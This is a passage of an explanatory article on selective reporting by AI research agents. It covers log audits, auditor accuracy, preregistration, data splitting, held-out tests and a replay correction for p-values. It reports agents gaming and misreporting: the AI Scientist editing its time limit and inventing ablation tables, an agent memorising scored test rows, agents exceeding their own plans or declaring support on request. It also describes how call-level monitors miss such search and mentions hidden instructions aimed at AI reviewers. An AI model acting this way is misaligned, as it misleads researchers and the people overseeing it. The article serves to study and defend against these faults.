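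Counting calls is also a poor way to count tests. Our agent used one call per regression, but it could have fitted all 30 in a loop within a single call.

### A search with only one test

The agent can produce the same misleading report without running any extra tests. Suppose that after call 5 it plots the five outcomes for all patients and for each age group, with error bars. The widest gap, relative to its error bar, is in missed appointments among patients under 60, so the agent runs only that regression and writes it up. The trace now has about ten calls and one test.

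If the agent always tests the widest gap in the plot, this single test is significant in about 46% of trials where the reminders have no effect, the same rate as before. The agent used the plot to choose which gap to test, so it didn't need to run the other regressions. This is the forking-paths problem that Gelman and Loken described, and even an accurate count of the tests here would show only one.

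These agents normally look at the data first. Gunsilius and colleagues found that in 94% of the minimum-wage runs, the agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps. In the rest, it spent those steps setting up its software. In 97.9% of runs, the agent ran some analysis before writing any script to a file. The researchers' instructions partly encouraged this, so the figures may be lower under other instructions.

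A reviewer could hardly forbid it. An agent that never looks at the data will not notice that someone recorded missing ages as 999.

### Attempts in other sessions

Suppose instead that the health service gives the job to ten fresh agents. Each runs three of the 30 regressions, reports all three and applies a Bonferroni correction for three tests. One of them gets the p-value of 0.012 for missed appointments among patients under 60, multiplies it by three and correctly reports an adjusted p-value of 0.036. A manager reads the ten reports and publishes only that one.

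The p-value would be 0.36 after correcting for all 30 tests. Every tool call in every session passes its check, and each agent's log is complete and matches its report. Only the manager reported selectively, perhaps without realising it, by treating the other nine reports as failed attempts.

A reviewer can detect this only with a record of every session on the same data. A harness can keep one for the sessions it runs, but it cannot record what the manager does with another company's agent or on another computer. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude such cases from their method by assuming that the user chooses the request without regard to the data and does not revise it after seeing results.

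### Edits to a limit

Call-level checks can also miss a changed time limit. Suppose the health service decided before the trial to count missed appointments over 12 months, and a settings file contains the line `months = 12`. The agent changes the 12 to a 9. In the same file, it changes the number of bars in a histogram from 12 to 9, and the two edits look almost the same when each call is checked alone.

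Both edits change one number in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, and the code runs correctly after either one, but only the first changes what the trial measures. The AI Scientist's change to its time limit was probably an edit of this kind, since editing the experiment file was the agent's job.

A reviewer can't tell much from the timing of an edit. In the minimum-wage runs, about 23.5% of agents changed the script with their final analysis after they started writing the report. Some of those edits may have followed a disappointing result, but others must have been ordinary corrections, and a reviewer who stopped every late edit would soon be overwhelmed.

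This gap is easier to close than the others because the missing information is about the user's intentions, which the user can supply. If the reviewer has a list of the values the user wants to keep fixed, they can see the change to `months` from a single call.

### What call-level checks catch

Checking each call can catch some serious faults. If the agent had reported a p-value that its script never produced, comparing the report with the script's output would have exposed it. The same comparison would expose the tables of ablation results that the AI Scientist invented.

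A reviewer checking individual calls can also catch broken code, such as a script that reads the wrong column, treats 999 as a real age or trains a model on test data. Luo and colleagues created examples of test data leaking into training by rewriting the code that divides the dataset, so anyone who read that code carefully could find the fault. Call-level checks can also block forbidden writes, such as changes to the raw data or the harness.

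Checking each tool call can catch result fishing if the agent does it openly. A script that fits 30 regressions, sorts them by p-value and prints only the first should worry any reviewer. But the whole search appears in one call only if the agent happens to divide its work that way.

Methods that deal with selection rely on this kind of checking. The correction by Gunsilius and colleagues assumes that the agent's code does what the agent claims, and Miao and colleagues calculate their m-value only from analyses that passed a review for major errors. Correcting for the choice between programs would achieve little if the programs were unsound.

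However, such checks may find fewer problems as models improve. Reviewers passed 99.5% of Luna's analyses, compared with 86% in the earlier belief experiment, which used an older model. Gunsilius and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid improvement, but the tasks and reviewers also differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Would a checker with a memory solve this?

A program could store every call and compare the final report with all of them, instead of checking each call in isolation.

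This works for the 40-call trace. The program would find 30 regressions in the log and one in the report, and could reject the report until the agent listed the others. It could also apply a correction for 30 tests, which would raise the p-value from 0.012 to 0.36. Luo and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, and found that a language model detected selective reporting and other faults more accurately with the logs and code than with the paper alone. They also warn that their methods may miss misuse that leaves no trace in the logs. So a checker with a memory can catch undisclosed attempts if the agent made them in sessions the checker has stored.

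Even a full log of tool calls cannot show what the agent would have done with different data. Two agents might both plot the outcomes of the reminder trial and then fit one regression, for missed appointments among patients under 60. The first would have fitted this regression whatever the plot looked like, because the codebook describes the reminders as an attempt to improve attendance among people of working age. The second fitted it because missed appointments in that group showed the widest gap on the plot. Their logs on this dataset are identical, so a checker that sees every call still cannot tell them apart, even though the first agent has a false positive rate of 5% and the second a rate of about 46%.

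The agents might record their reasons, but the second could easily write the same sentence about working-age patients as the first. Luna's log on the immigration question did not reliably show how it had chosen.

Correcting for the number of tests in the log has a related weakness, because that number also depends on the data. On the full minimum-wage data, Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and applied a Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. A checker with a memory would have done the same calculation. But when Gunsilius and colleagues re-ran Sol on parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In 200 runs with the treatment shuffled, it ranged from 12 to 1,252.

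Between 25% and 36% of Sol's repeat runs also ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. A valid correction would have to include every analysis that Sol might have reported on some dataset, so a list of 26 is too short to guarantee validity. The repeat runs produced 129 different analyses. Correcting for 26 already makes the finding statistically insignificant, and correcting for 38 would raise the original p-value to 1.

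A log-based correction can err in either direction. It may be far too strict for an agent that ran many regressions but would have reported the same one regardless, and it makes no adjustment for an agent that looked at a plot and ran a single test. Gunsilius and colleagues consider a correction for 26 tests much too severe in this case, and their argument does not imply that such a correction is usually too lenient.

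If a log shows that the agent committed to one complete analysis before it opened the data, and then carried it out, the data cannot have influenced the choice. Otherwise, someone has to run the agent on other data and see which analysis it chooses. In the repeat runs by Gunsilius and colleagues on the minimum-wage data, Luna chose the same analysis again in 12.6% of the samples where its result looked at least as significant as the original, and in 7.2% of the rest. Nobody could have found this difference in the log of any one run.

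## Can an auditor find selective reporting from the paper, the code and the logs?

A journal reviewer may receive only a finished paper, or a paper and some code. Luo and colleagues tested how much the missing records matter by having a language model look for faults in AI-generated research, either with the paper alone or with the paper, logs and code.

For each of four faults, the researchers assembled a set of 200 projects from the output of AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. Half the projects in each set had the fault. Where a fault was rare or absent in the original projects, they inserted it by hand and sometimes edited the logs to match. The auditor was a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model. It checked for one fault at a time, following written rules, and answered yes or no with an explanation.

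The auditor was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. In the table, "caught" is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
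|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The extra records more than doubled the share of selection cases caught, but they did not reduce false alarms, and a third of the cases still went undetected.

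Luo and colleagues report a p-value below one in ten million for the improvement on each fault. Their accuracies don't support that for selection, where correct answers rose from 107 to 140 out of 200. That increase gives a p-value of about 0.001, so it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Ordinary selection may be harder to catch than these figures suggest. One of the auditor's rules was to check whether the test score was much higher than both the training and validation scores. Luo and colleagues had created that mismatch by hand in their selection test. An agent that keeps the luckiest of twenty similar runs leaves a much smaller gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 test items, the best of twenty equally good models scored only about 2.4 points too high.

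A better auditor might find more, however. Luo and colleagues tried only this model, and many stronger ones have appeared since. Their printed prompt for selection also ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage. This is probably a copying error, but if the auditor received that prompt, it may have answered the wrong question in some cases.

### How many flagged papers are really at fault?

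Half the projects in the experiment had the fault. Nobody knows what share of real submissions have it, and the probability that a flagged submission has the fault depends heavily on that share.

Suppose 1,000 papers arrive with full records and 200 of them report selectively. At the measured rates, the auditor flags 134 of those 200, along with 216 of the 800 sound papers. Only 134 of the 350 flagged papers, or about 38%, have the fault. More generally, if a share b of all papers has the fault, the share among flagged papers is

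0.67b / (0.67b + 0.27(1 − b))

| Share of all papers with the fault | Share of flagged papers with it, paper alone | Share of flagged papers with it, logs and code | Share of cleared papers with it, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 24% | 38% | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% | 31% |

A journal that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject more honest papers than selective ones, unless selective reporting was quite common. It makes more sense to have a person read the logs of each flagged paper, though that means reading 350 sets of logs to find 134 cases.

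False alarms are the main obstacle. If 20% of papers have the fault and the auditor still catches 67% of them, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 4% for four out of five flags to be correct. The measured rates of 67% and 27% are rough, because each comes from about 100 projects and has a standard error of four to five percentage points.

### What a reviewer learns from one analysis

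Human experts may judge better than a cheap language model. In the belief experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reported analyses. Three human reviewers, deciding by majority, passed 31 of 40 (78%), but they often disagreed.

Miao and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers using Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They chose it because the more common measure, Cohen's kappa, can be misleadingly low when most items pass. Pairs of human reviewers averaged 0.30.

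The reviewers passed 69% of analyses on average. At that pass rate, an AC1 of 0.30 means that two reviewers agreed on roughly 60% of analyses, compared with 57% for two people who each passed 69% at random. Three such people would produce a majority pass for 77% of analyses, and the observed figure was 78%. The analyses may well have been sound, with each reviewer objecting to a few for personal reasons, but the verdicts are weak evidence that they were.

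The AI reviewer's pass rate barely changed across three runs. Its verdicts matched the human majority's on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), which Miao and colleagues call moderate agreement. Two reviewers who each pass three-quarters of analyses would agree on more than 60% of them by chance.

The reviewers' only task was to look for serious errors, and a sound analysis should pass that check no matter how the agent chose it. Better reviewers would therefore not have solved the problem of selection.

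A pass would be evidence against selection only if selected analyses failed more often than others. An agent that can choose from a hundred sound analyses does not need to choose a flawed one. Suppose 20% of analyses are selected for their results, and selected and unselected analyses both pass 86% of the time. Then 20% of the analyses that pass are selected, so the reviewer learns nothing about selection from a pass.

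A description of an analysis can still reveal which result its choices favour. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict from such descriptions whether an immigration model would give a positive or a negative estimate. Given one model of each kind, it would rank the positive one higher about 92% of the time. An auditor could use a tool like this to notice when every choice in a paper favours the same conclusion. However, the program learned from thousands of logged models, so someone would have to run and store a large search to build such a tool. An author might also have sound reasons for making choices that all favour one result.

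### How to audit a log

With a full log, the auditor can start by counting the attempts, measured as fitted models rather than tool calls. The auditor should also note any plots or tables that compared outcomes or groups before the agent settled on its analysis.

Next, the auditor matches every number in the paper to the run that produced it. Searching the agent's files for the number is a poor way to do this. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87% to 95% of numbers that belong to a different run, metric or experiment.

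They wrote a program that also compares the words around each number in the paper with the labels on the possible sources, and checks how well nearby decoy values would fit. It certified 85 of the numbers that people had labelled by hand, and identified the right source for 78 of them (92%). But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers it checked. Human annotators could trace most of the rest (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a person should check any number the program can't match before treating it as an error. A language model given the same evidence traced more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

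Third, the auditor compares the data the agent used with the data the paper names, checking which file the final run loaded, how many rows it kept and whether the code generated any data. Luo and colleagues found undisclosed subsets and synthetic datasets this way, in several cases after noticing scores that should have been impossible. Real datasets seldom have a known maximum achievable score, so the auditor has to check even when the scores look ordinary.

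The auditor then lists the runs that the paper leaves out, sets aside the crashes, and asks whether any of the finished analyses would change how a reader interprets the main result. If the agent discarded a run because of a bug, the auditor can also check whether the runs it kept had the same bug, because an agent that looks for bugs only in disappointing runs is selecting runs by their results.

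Finally, the auditor compares the first and last versions of every settings file, looking for changes to a time limit, a follow-up period, a rule for excluding participants or the definition of an outcome. The log should show whether the agent made each change before or after it saw a result.

### What defeats the audit

All of this depends on a complete and accurate record. If the agent writes the log itself, it can omit an attempt from the log as easily as from the paper. If the infrastructure records the log, the agent will find it harder to alter, but a person with access to the files can still change it. In the detection experiment, Luo and colleagues inserted faults into code by hand and edited logs to match. An author could do the same to hide a fault.

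An author can also submit one complete session and delete the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey that found that released AI-scientist systems seldom expose the random seeds, traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result, so an auditor may have no other record to compare with the submitted session.

A user can easily exploit this by rerunning the agent. Suppose that, on a particular dataset, an agent reports the conclusion its user wants in 15% of sessions. The data stay the same and only the agent's random choices vary, so the sessions are independent. A user who runs ten sessions has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85^10) of getting at least one report with that conclusion. The complete log of that session can then pass every step of the audit.

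Instructions hidden in a log might also influence a language model that audits it, though the detection experiment did not test for this. Luo and colleagues point to reports that researchers had hidden messages in their papers to influence AI reviewers, and to work showing that this can succeed.

### What journals require

According to *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), leading journals in economics and political science already require authors to post their data and code, and some re-run the analysis before publication. *Science* requires authors to share the data and code behind every research article it publishes. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the journal has worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether authors comply.

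Data and code can help expose fabrication, but not the analyses an author ran and left out. Checking them also takes a lot of work, because authors organise and document their files in many different ways. *Scaling Reproducibility* describes an AI workflow intended to reduce this work.

Luo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences mostly evaluated the final manuscript, sometimes with its code. They recommended that venues require the complete logs and code for any paper produced by an AI scientist, and that reviewers audit them. An auditor could then at least count the attempts and list the discarded runs from the submitted session.

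### When robustness checks become cheap

Editors can also test a finding by asking for robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with, for example, different controls or a different sample. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argued in a 2026 working paper that these checks lose their value when an author can run them easily and choose which to show.

In Sekeres's model in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, an editor publishes if the author submits a fixed number of favourable tests. The author can run as many tests as the budget allows and leave out the unfavourable ones. With a large enough budget, even a false hypothesis will yield the required number of favourable tests, so the editor learns almost nothing from receiving them.

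Suppose 20% of submitted hypotheses are true. The tests are independent, and each has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The editor requires five favourable tests.

| Tests the author can run | Chance that a false hypothesis yields five favourable tests | Chance that a hypothesis with five favourable tests is true |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% |
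| 50 | 10% | 71% |
| 100 | 56% | 31% |
| 200 | 97% | 20% |

With 200 tests available, the five favourable results leave the editor's estimate unchanged at 20%. Sekeres acknowledges a weakness of the model, which is that real tests of one hypothesis are usually correlated. Correlation would change these numbers, and the editor would need to know how strong it is to adjust for it.

The blogger dyb, in *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, summarises estimates for economics from Fishman and Sekeres's working paper. An automated reanalysis took 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a replication study took 40 hours, which makes automated testing about 172 times faster. At that speed, a journal would need about 7,000 favourable checks per paper, instead of 50, to keep false discoveries at 5% of accepted findings. By dyb's account, Fishman and Sekeres present the 7,000 as an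 illustration and recognise that no author could supply that many checks. The ratio of 172 comes from a single comparison, so it could be far off for other agents or kinds of study.

Stricter significance thresholds are a poor substitute for requiring more disclosed checks, according to the same summary. Stricter thresholds encourage authors to search harder for a significant result, while more disclosed checks give the editor more evidence.

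Sekeres proposes that the editor draw the tests at random from a list of reasonable analyses fixed before anyone saw the results, and ask the author or a referee to run them. In the example above, one favourable test drawn this way raises the chance that the hypothesis is true from 20% to 80%, and two raise it to about 98%. Five favourable tests that the author picked from a hundred raise it only to 31%.

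This is attractive for research by agents because the editor doesn't need the author's logs, or to know how many analyses the agent tried or how many sessions the user deleted, as long as the author couldn't choose the list or the hypothesis after seeing results. Agents could also make the extra tests cheap for the journal to run. But somebody still has to choose the analyses. A list that is too narrow leaves out analyses that might overturn the finding, and one that is too broad includes tests of a different question, whose failure doesn't count against the original claim.

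Random tests also fail if the author can search through hypotheses as well as analyses. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing even when the editor runs every test on the list. An agent that tries 100 independent false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that would pass. It can then submit only that hypothesis, which will pass the editor's tests.

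## What can be fixed before the agent starts?

A user can prevent much of this selection by setting limits, before the agent's first tool call, on what it may see, change or leave out. Researchers have tested some of these limits on agents. Support for the others comes from statistical theory or from practice among human researchers.

### A plan written before the data

Researchers who preregister a study write down the hypothesis, sample, exclusions, outcome and test before they collect the data, and deposit the plan with a time stamp. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The equivalent for an agent is a complete specification in the first prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that this would remove the selection they measured. It guards against choosing a single test after looking at a plot, as well as against running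 a hundred regressions and selecting among them.

Drafting ten plans and filing one does no harm if nobody has run any of them. But a user could file ten plans separately, have an agent run them all and publish only the one that succeeded. If there is no effect and the tests are independent, at least one will be significant at the 5% level 40% of the time, and the published study's plan will have a genuine time stamp.

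*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. If an agent tried ten plans and reported one, a reader could then find the other nine, provided that the harness files them automatically and the user can't delete them.

A plan also gives little protection if the data were already known. A language model may have read several papers that analysed a public dataset, so it can plan an analysis that already worked in one of them. Keeping the data file closed until the plan is locked does not prevent this.

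### Do agents keep to their own plans?

Asking the agent to write the plan is convenient but does not ensure that the agent follows it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code and Codex each made 20 attempts at the immigration question and wrote a research design for every attempt. Claude Code's designs implied about 20 specifications on average, but it ran 2.6 times as many as planned and exceeded its plan in every run. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs produced from 2 to 58 specifications. Human teams ran 1.8 times as many specifications as they had registered.

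The researchers also told the agents to choose the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that share rose only from three in 20 to five in 20.

The researchers attribute Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the biased instruction, 12 of its 20 plans did not state what would count as support, compared with nine of 20 normally. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 runs declared support, including at least six of the eight whose plans contained a rule. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. A plan should therefore include a decision rule, and something other than the agent should apply it.

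*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a registry that lets an agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its recorded probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. The value of this rule depends on how the agent arrives at the probability.

Plans also need a way to handle accidents. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) was a preregistered experiment with 15 planned runs, and the researchers kept an append-only log of departures from the plan. When one run kept failing, they wrote in the log before the fifth attempt that another failure would count as missing data. It failed again, and they followed that rule. The paired comparisons therefore lack the largest of the five test subjects, but readers know why.

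### Tests on data that do not exist yet

Preregistration is most convincing when nobody could have seen the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies this idea to studies that use a language model to label data. A researcher can reword the prompt until the labels give the desired result, and an ordinary preregistration can't rule this out because the researcher could have tried prompts on the model before registering. The paper proposes that the researcher preregister the whole procedure, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

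The researchers tested this with 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time, so a claim that people had cut down would be false. In the other task, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which the researchers presumed were all written by humans. Settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next model in 32 of 44 cases for the diaries and 17 of 23 for the reviews.

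The diary figure needs a baseline, because the threshold for a false effect was only 53 of 100 pairs, which a fair coin would reach 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of the usable combinations of model and settings reached it (44 of 184). Settings that had worked on the previous model reached it 27% of the time (12 of 44), so they did almost no better than settings picked at random. Removing the advantage of chosen settings is about the most that preregistration can achieve. The remaining false effects come mainly from the loose threshold.

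A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a new model. Thomas and colleagues simulated the opportunistic researcher and did not test research agents. But a user could likewise lock an agent's analysis now and run it on data that arrive later, such as next month's sales or the next wave of a survey.

### Splitting the data

When no new data are coming, the user can randomly split the existing data in two. The agent explores one part freely and commits to one analysis, which the harness runs once on the other part. If there is no effect, that analysis has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, however long the agent searched.

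Testing on only part of the sample reduces power, the probability of detecting a real effect. If a test on the full sample has 80% power, the true effect is about 2.80 standard errors from zero. Halving the sample multiplies the standard error by √2, so the effect is only 1.98 standard errors from zero, barely above the 1.96 needed for significance.

| Share of the data kept for the final test | Power of that test |
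|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 20% | 24% |

The agent also has to find the right analysis in the part of the data it explores. Suppose the 30 regressions from the invented trial of text-message reminders are independent and only one tests a real effect. If the agent explores half the data and picks the smallest p-value, it will choose the right regression about 38% of the time. It will then confirm the effect in about half of those cases, so its chance of success is roughly 20%. If the user had instead listed all 30 in advance and tested them on the full data with a Bonferroni correction, the chance would have been about 37%.

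Splitting the data therefore suits searches where nobody can list the analyses beforehand. When a user can list every analysis of interest, testing them all is often better.

A data split fails if the agent can open the second file, or if it can try several random seeds for the split. It also fails if related records, such as two visits by one patient, end up in both parts. If the first confirmation result is disappointing and the user sends the agent back for another, the second part of the data is no longer unseen. The guarantee that splitting offers comes from statistical theory. Gunsilius and colleagues mention splitting as a possible solution but don't test it.

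### How feedback uses up a test set

In machine learning, the second part of the data is the test set. Each score on it reveals a little about the answers, even if nobody sees them.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50%. If an agent submits 100 sets of random guesses, the best will score about 54%. The agent can score higher by keeping every set that scored above 50%, reversing the answers in every set that scored below, and taking a majority vote on each question. The vote scores about 60% on the same test set but would still score 50% on new questions.

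A harness can prevent this by keeping the test set out of the agent's reach, returning only scores and counting the requests. If the agent is limited to one request, the score is as good as one from a fresh test. Dwork and colleagues (2015) designed a scheme that allows more requests, the reusable holdout. A program compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the held-out answers. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops returning scores.

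An agent can therefore ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting, meaning a good training score that does not carry over. The answers are less precise, and the holdout must be fairly large, because the noise has to hide individual items without obscuring the differences that matter. The Ladder, a related scheme for public leaderboards, releases a new score only when it improves on the previous best by a set amount. The support for both schemes is mainly mathematical.

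Simpler versions have been used with agents, and the evidence is mixed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compared two agents in an unattended research loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One memorised the rows it was scored on. After the researchers added a paragraph saying there was a held-out set, the memorising stopped and the large gap between the agents' scores disappeared. That is a big effect for one paragraph, but it comes from a single task.

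*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve other agents against a set of test cases. The system fixes a held-out portion of the cases at the start and extracts only its overall pass rate after each round. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. The researchers consider the close match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two more passes, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. They concede that their other held-out sets, of four to eight cases, show little.

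### Choosing on validation scores only

It would take almost no effort to hide test results from the components of AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory that choose between candidates, but Luo and colleagues did not rerun either system with this change.

The closest measurement comes from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research agent built at Meta. The researchers gave the agent 80% of the labelled data for training. They used another 10% to score candidates during the search and the last 10% only to choose the final one. The agent never saw the labels in either 10%, and a separate container computed the scores so that the agent could not report its own.

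The agent was tested on 30 Kaggle competitions, with its entries ranked against those of human competitors. With these protections, it reached an average percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. A version that evaluated its own work on splits it had made itself reached 56.8 and 56.3, so the protections evidently helped more than setting aside a fifth of the training data hurt. (The article's text gives slightly smaller gains than its table, 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

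However, the separate 10% for the final choice contributed little, since choosing on the search scores gave nearly the same test performance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit most of the gain to scoring every candidate on the same fixed data. In the unprotected version, a lucky split or a bug could make a poor candidate look excellent and misdirect the search. The researchers add that overfitting to the search scores may still become a problem with more computing power. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen models and did not count false claims in research reports.

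The winner's validation score is still inflated by luck, so a report should not quote it as the result.

### Limits and records out of the agent's reach

To prevent edits like the AI Scientist's change to its time limit, a separate process with permissions the agent lacks can stop the run, compute the score and write the record. AIRA2, for example, computes scores in a separate container.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement for experiments. The coding agent can read and write files in its working directory but can't run Python. When it has finished a script, the surrounding system runs a fixed command. The agent therefore can't try an analysis without going through the system. Debugging is slower because the agent can't run a line of code to see whether it works.

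Even with this arrangement, the system would record a script that fits 30 models in a loop as a single run. To prevent that, the process outside the agent also has to control the data and the scoring, so that the agent must request each score and the process can count the requests.

### Reporting every run

If an outside process keeps the record, it can also put the number of attempts beside the headline result. This takes almost no effort and prevents the simplest kind of selective reporting. But the reader still has to decide what the number means. A developer can instead make the rule for accepting a result depend on the number of attempts.

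Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, did this for agents that look for trading strategies in past market data. After each trial, the harness recalculates the score that the luckiest of all the trials so far would be expected to reach:

required score = (spread of the scores so far) × K(N)

The spread is the standard deviation, and K(N) is roughly how many standard deviations the best of N random draws lies above the average, about 2.5 for a hundred trials. The harness accepts only strategies that beat this score, and checks again at the end. With this rule, 36 of 37 searches reported finding nothing they could certify, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. Returns on later data were compatible with zero in every group, with or without the rule, so the refusals look right. These results do not show how often the rule would reject a strategy that really works.

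Gençay showed mathematically that the rule has a loophole. An unremarkable trial raises N slightly but reduces the spread by more, so the required score falls. By the formula, an agent that follows 50 varied trials with 50 that all score exactly the average lowers the required score by about 22%. Setting a minimum spread in advance limits the drop. Never letting the required score fall closes the loophole but makes the test stricter.

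In the same study, a hundred recorded trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones because so many strategies behaved alike. A raw count can therefore greatly overstate the number of independent trials, so a report should also list the runs or at least describe how they differed.

### Does this take away what agents are for?

Gunsilius and colleagues object that a complete plan limits the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that people seldom use agents with such a plan. An economist who already knows the outcome, the sample and the controls needs little more than a script. Much of an agent's value comes from noticing what the economist did not think of, and Gunsilius and colleagues expect splitting the data to restrict this too.

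The objection is weaker against a locked final test than against a locked plan. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) lets its agent consult one evaluator freely and measures the result with another, which the agent may not use to guide the search. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) adapts a convention from particle physics, where researchers develop an analysis on simulated data and apply it to the real measurements only once the method is fixed. An agent has up to 7.5 hours and web access to build its analysis. The benchmark then freezes the code and runs it in isolation on datasets whose true values the agent has never seen. The agent can explore however it likes in those hours, and frozen code leaves less room for interpretation than a frozen written plan.

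A randomised trial allows something similar without giving up any data. The health service could shuffle the column that records who received reminders before handing over the file. The agent could still find the missing ages coded as 999, choose sensible controls and write its program. The harness would then run the program once with the real column. If reminders have no effect on anyone, the agent can't learn from the shuffled file who really received them, so it can't choose an analysis based on the result it would give. But it also can't discover that reminders worked only for younger patients, unless that comparison was already in its program.

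Separating exploration from confirmation is hardest when data are scarce. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, half of Claude Code's runs on the immigration question used a sample of 13 countries. Splitting that sample would leave six or seven countries in each half, and the next survey wave may be years away. Shuffling is less convincing here because nobody assigned immigration at random. With so little data, an agent that explores at all will usually have seen all of it before settling on a test.

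## Can a result be corrected after the agent has searched?

Often the agent has already picked its finding from the full dataset, without a plan fixed in advance or any held-out data. The finding's p-value is then probably too small, by an amount that depends on how strongly the result influenced the agent's choice. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this influence by rerunning the agent on other versions of the data. Miao and colleagues compare the finding with thousands of other analyses of the same data.

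### Running the agent again

The replay correction starts after the agent has finished, with the analysis it chose, the program that runs that analysis, and the p-value u from the full data. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a random subsample, such as 200 of 2,000 participants, and run the original program on it unchanged.
2. Put the subsample in a "favourable" group if the program's p-value there is u or lower, and in an "unfavourable" group otherwise. Keep drawing until both groups are full.
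3. Give each subsample to a fresh agent with the original prompt, and let it explore and choose as the first one did.
4. Ask each agent to state the model and null hypothesis it settled on. Only then show it the original agent's description and ask whether the two analyses are the same.
5. Record how often the agents chose the original analysis in the favourable group (a₁) and in the unfavourable group (a₀).

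The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If there is no effect, the original program gives a p-value of u or lower on a share u of all datasets, so the denominator is the overall probability that the agent chooses this analysis. The numerator is the part of that probability from datasets where the result looks at least as good as the reported one. If the result doesn't influence the choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the formula gives u. The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by u.

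The weight stays at u even when a real effect makes the share of favourable subsamples far larger than u. A p-value is calculated assuming there is no effect, so the formula must use the proportions expected under that assumption.

An agent can react to anything odd in its files, so the subsamples have to look like ordinary datasets. The usual bootstrap draws rows with replacement, which leaves duplicates that an agent may notice, so Gunsilius and colleagues draw without replacement. In their early experiments, agents spent part of the analysis trying to explain why the codebook gave a different sample size from the data, so the researchers now edit the codebook to match each subsample.

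Nearly all of the time goes to running the agents. In some experiments, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run, so it makes sense to run the program on many subsamples first and replay the agent only where needed. Using a pilot round to decide how to divide the replays between the two groups cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

### Two worked corrections

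Take the artificial selector that looks at six independent null outcomes and reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Suppose it reports the third outcome, with a p-value of 0.05. When the third outcome has a p-value of 0.05 or lower, the selector reports it about 74% of the time. Otherwise it reports it about 13.7% of the time. The corrected p-value is

0.05 × 0.74 / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.137) ≈ 0.22

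The multiplier is about 4.4. To get a corrected p-value of 0.05, the selector would have to report one of about 0.01.

Now suppose, with invented counts, that an agent reports a p-value of 0.02. Fresh agents choose the same analysis in 20 of 200 favourable replays and 2 of 400 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 10% and a₀ is 0.5%. The corrected p-value is

0.02 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 0.29

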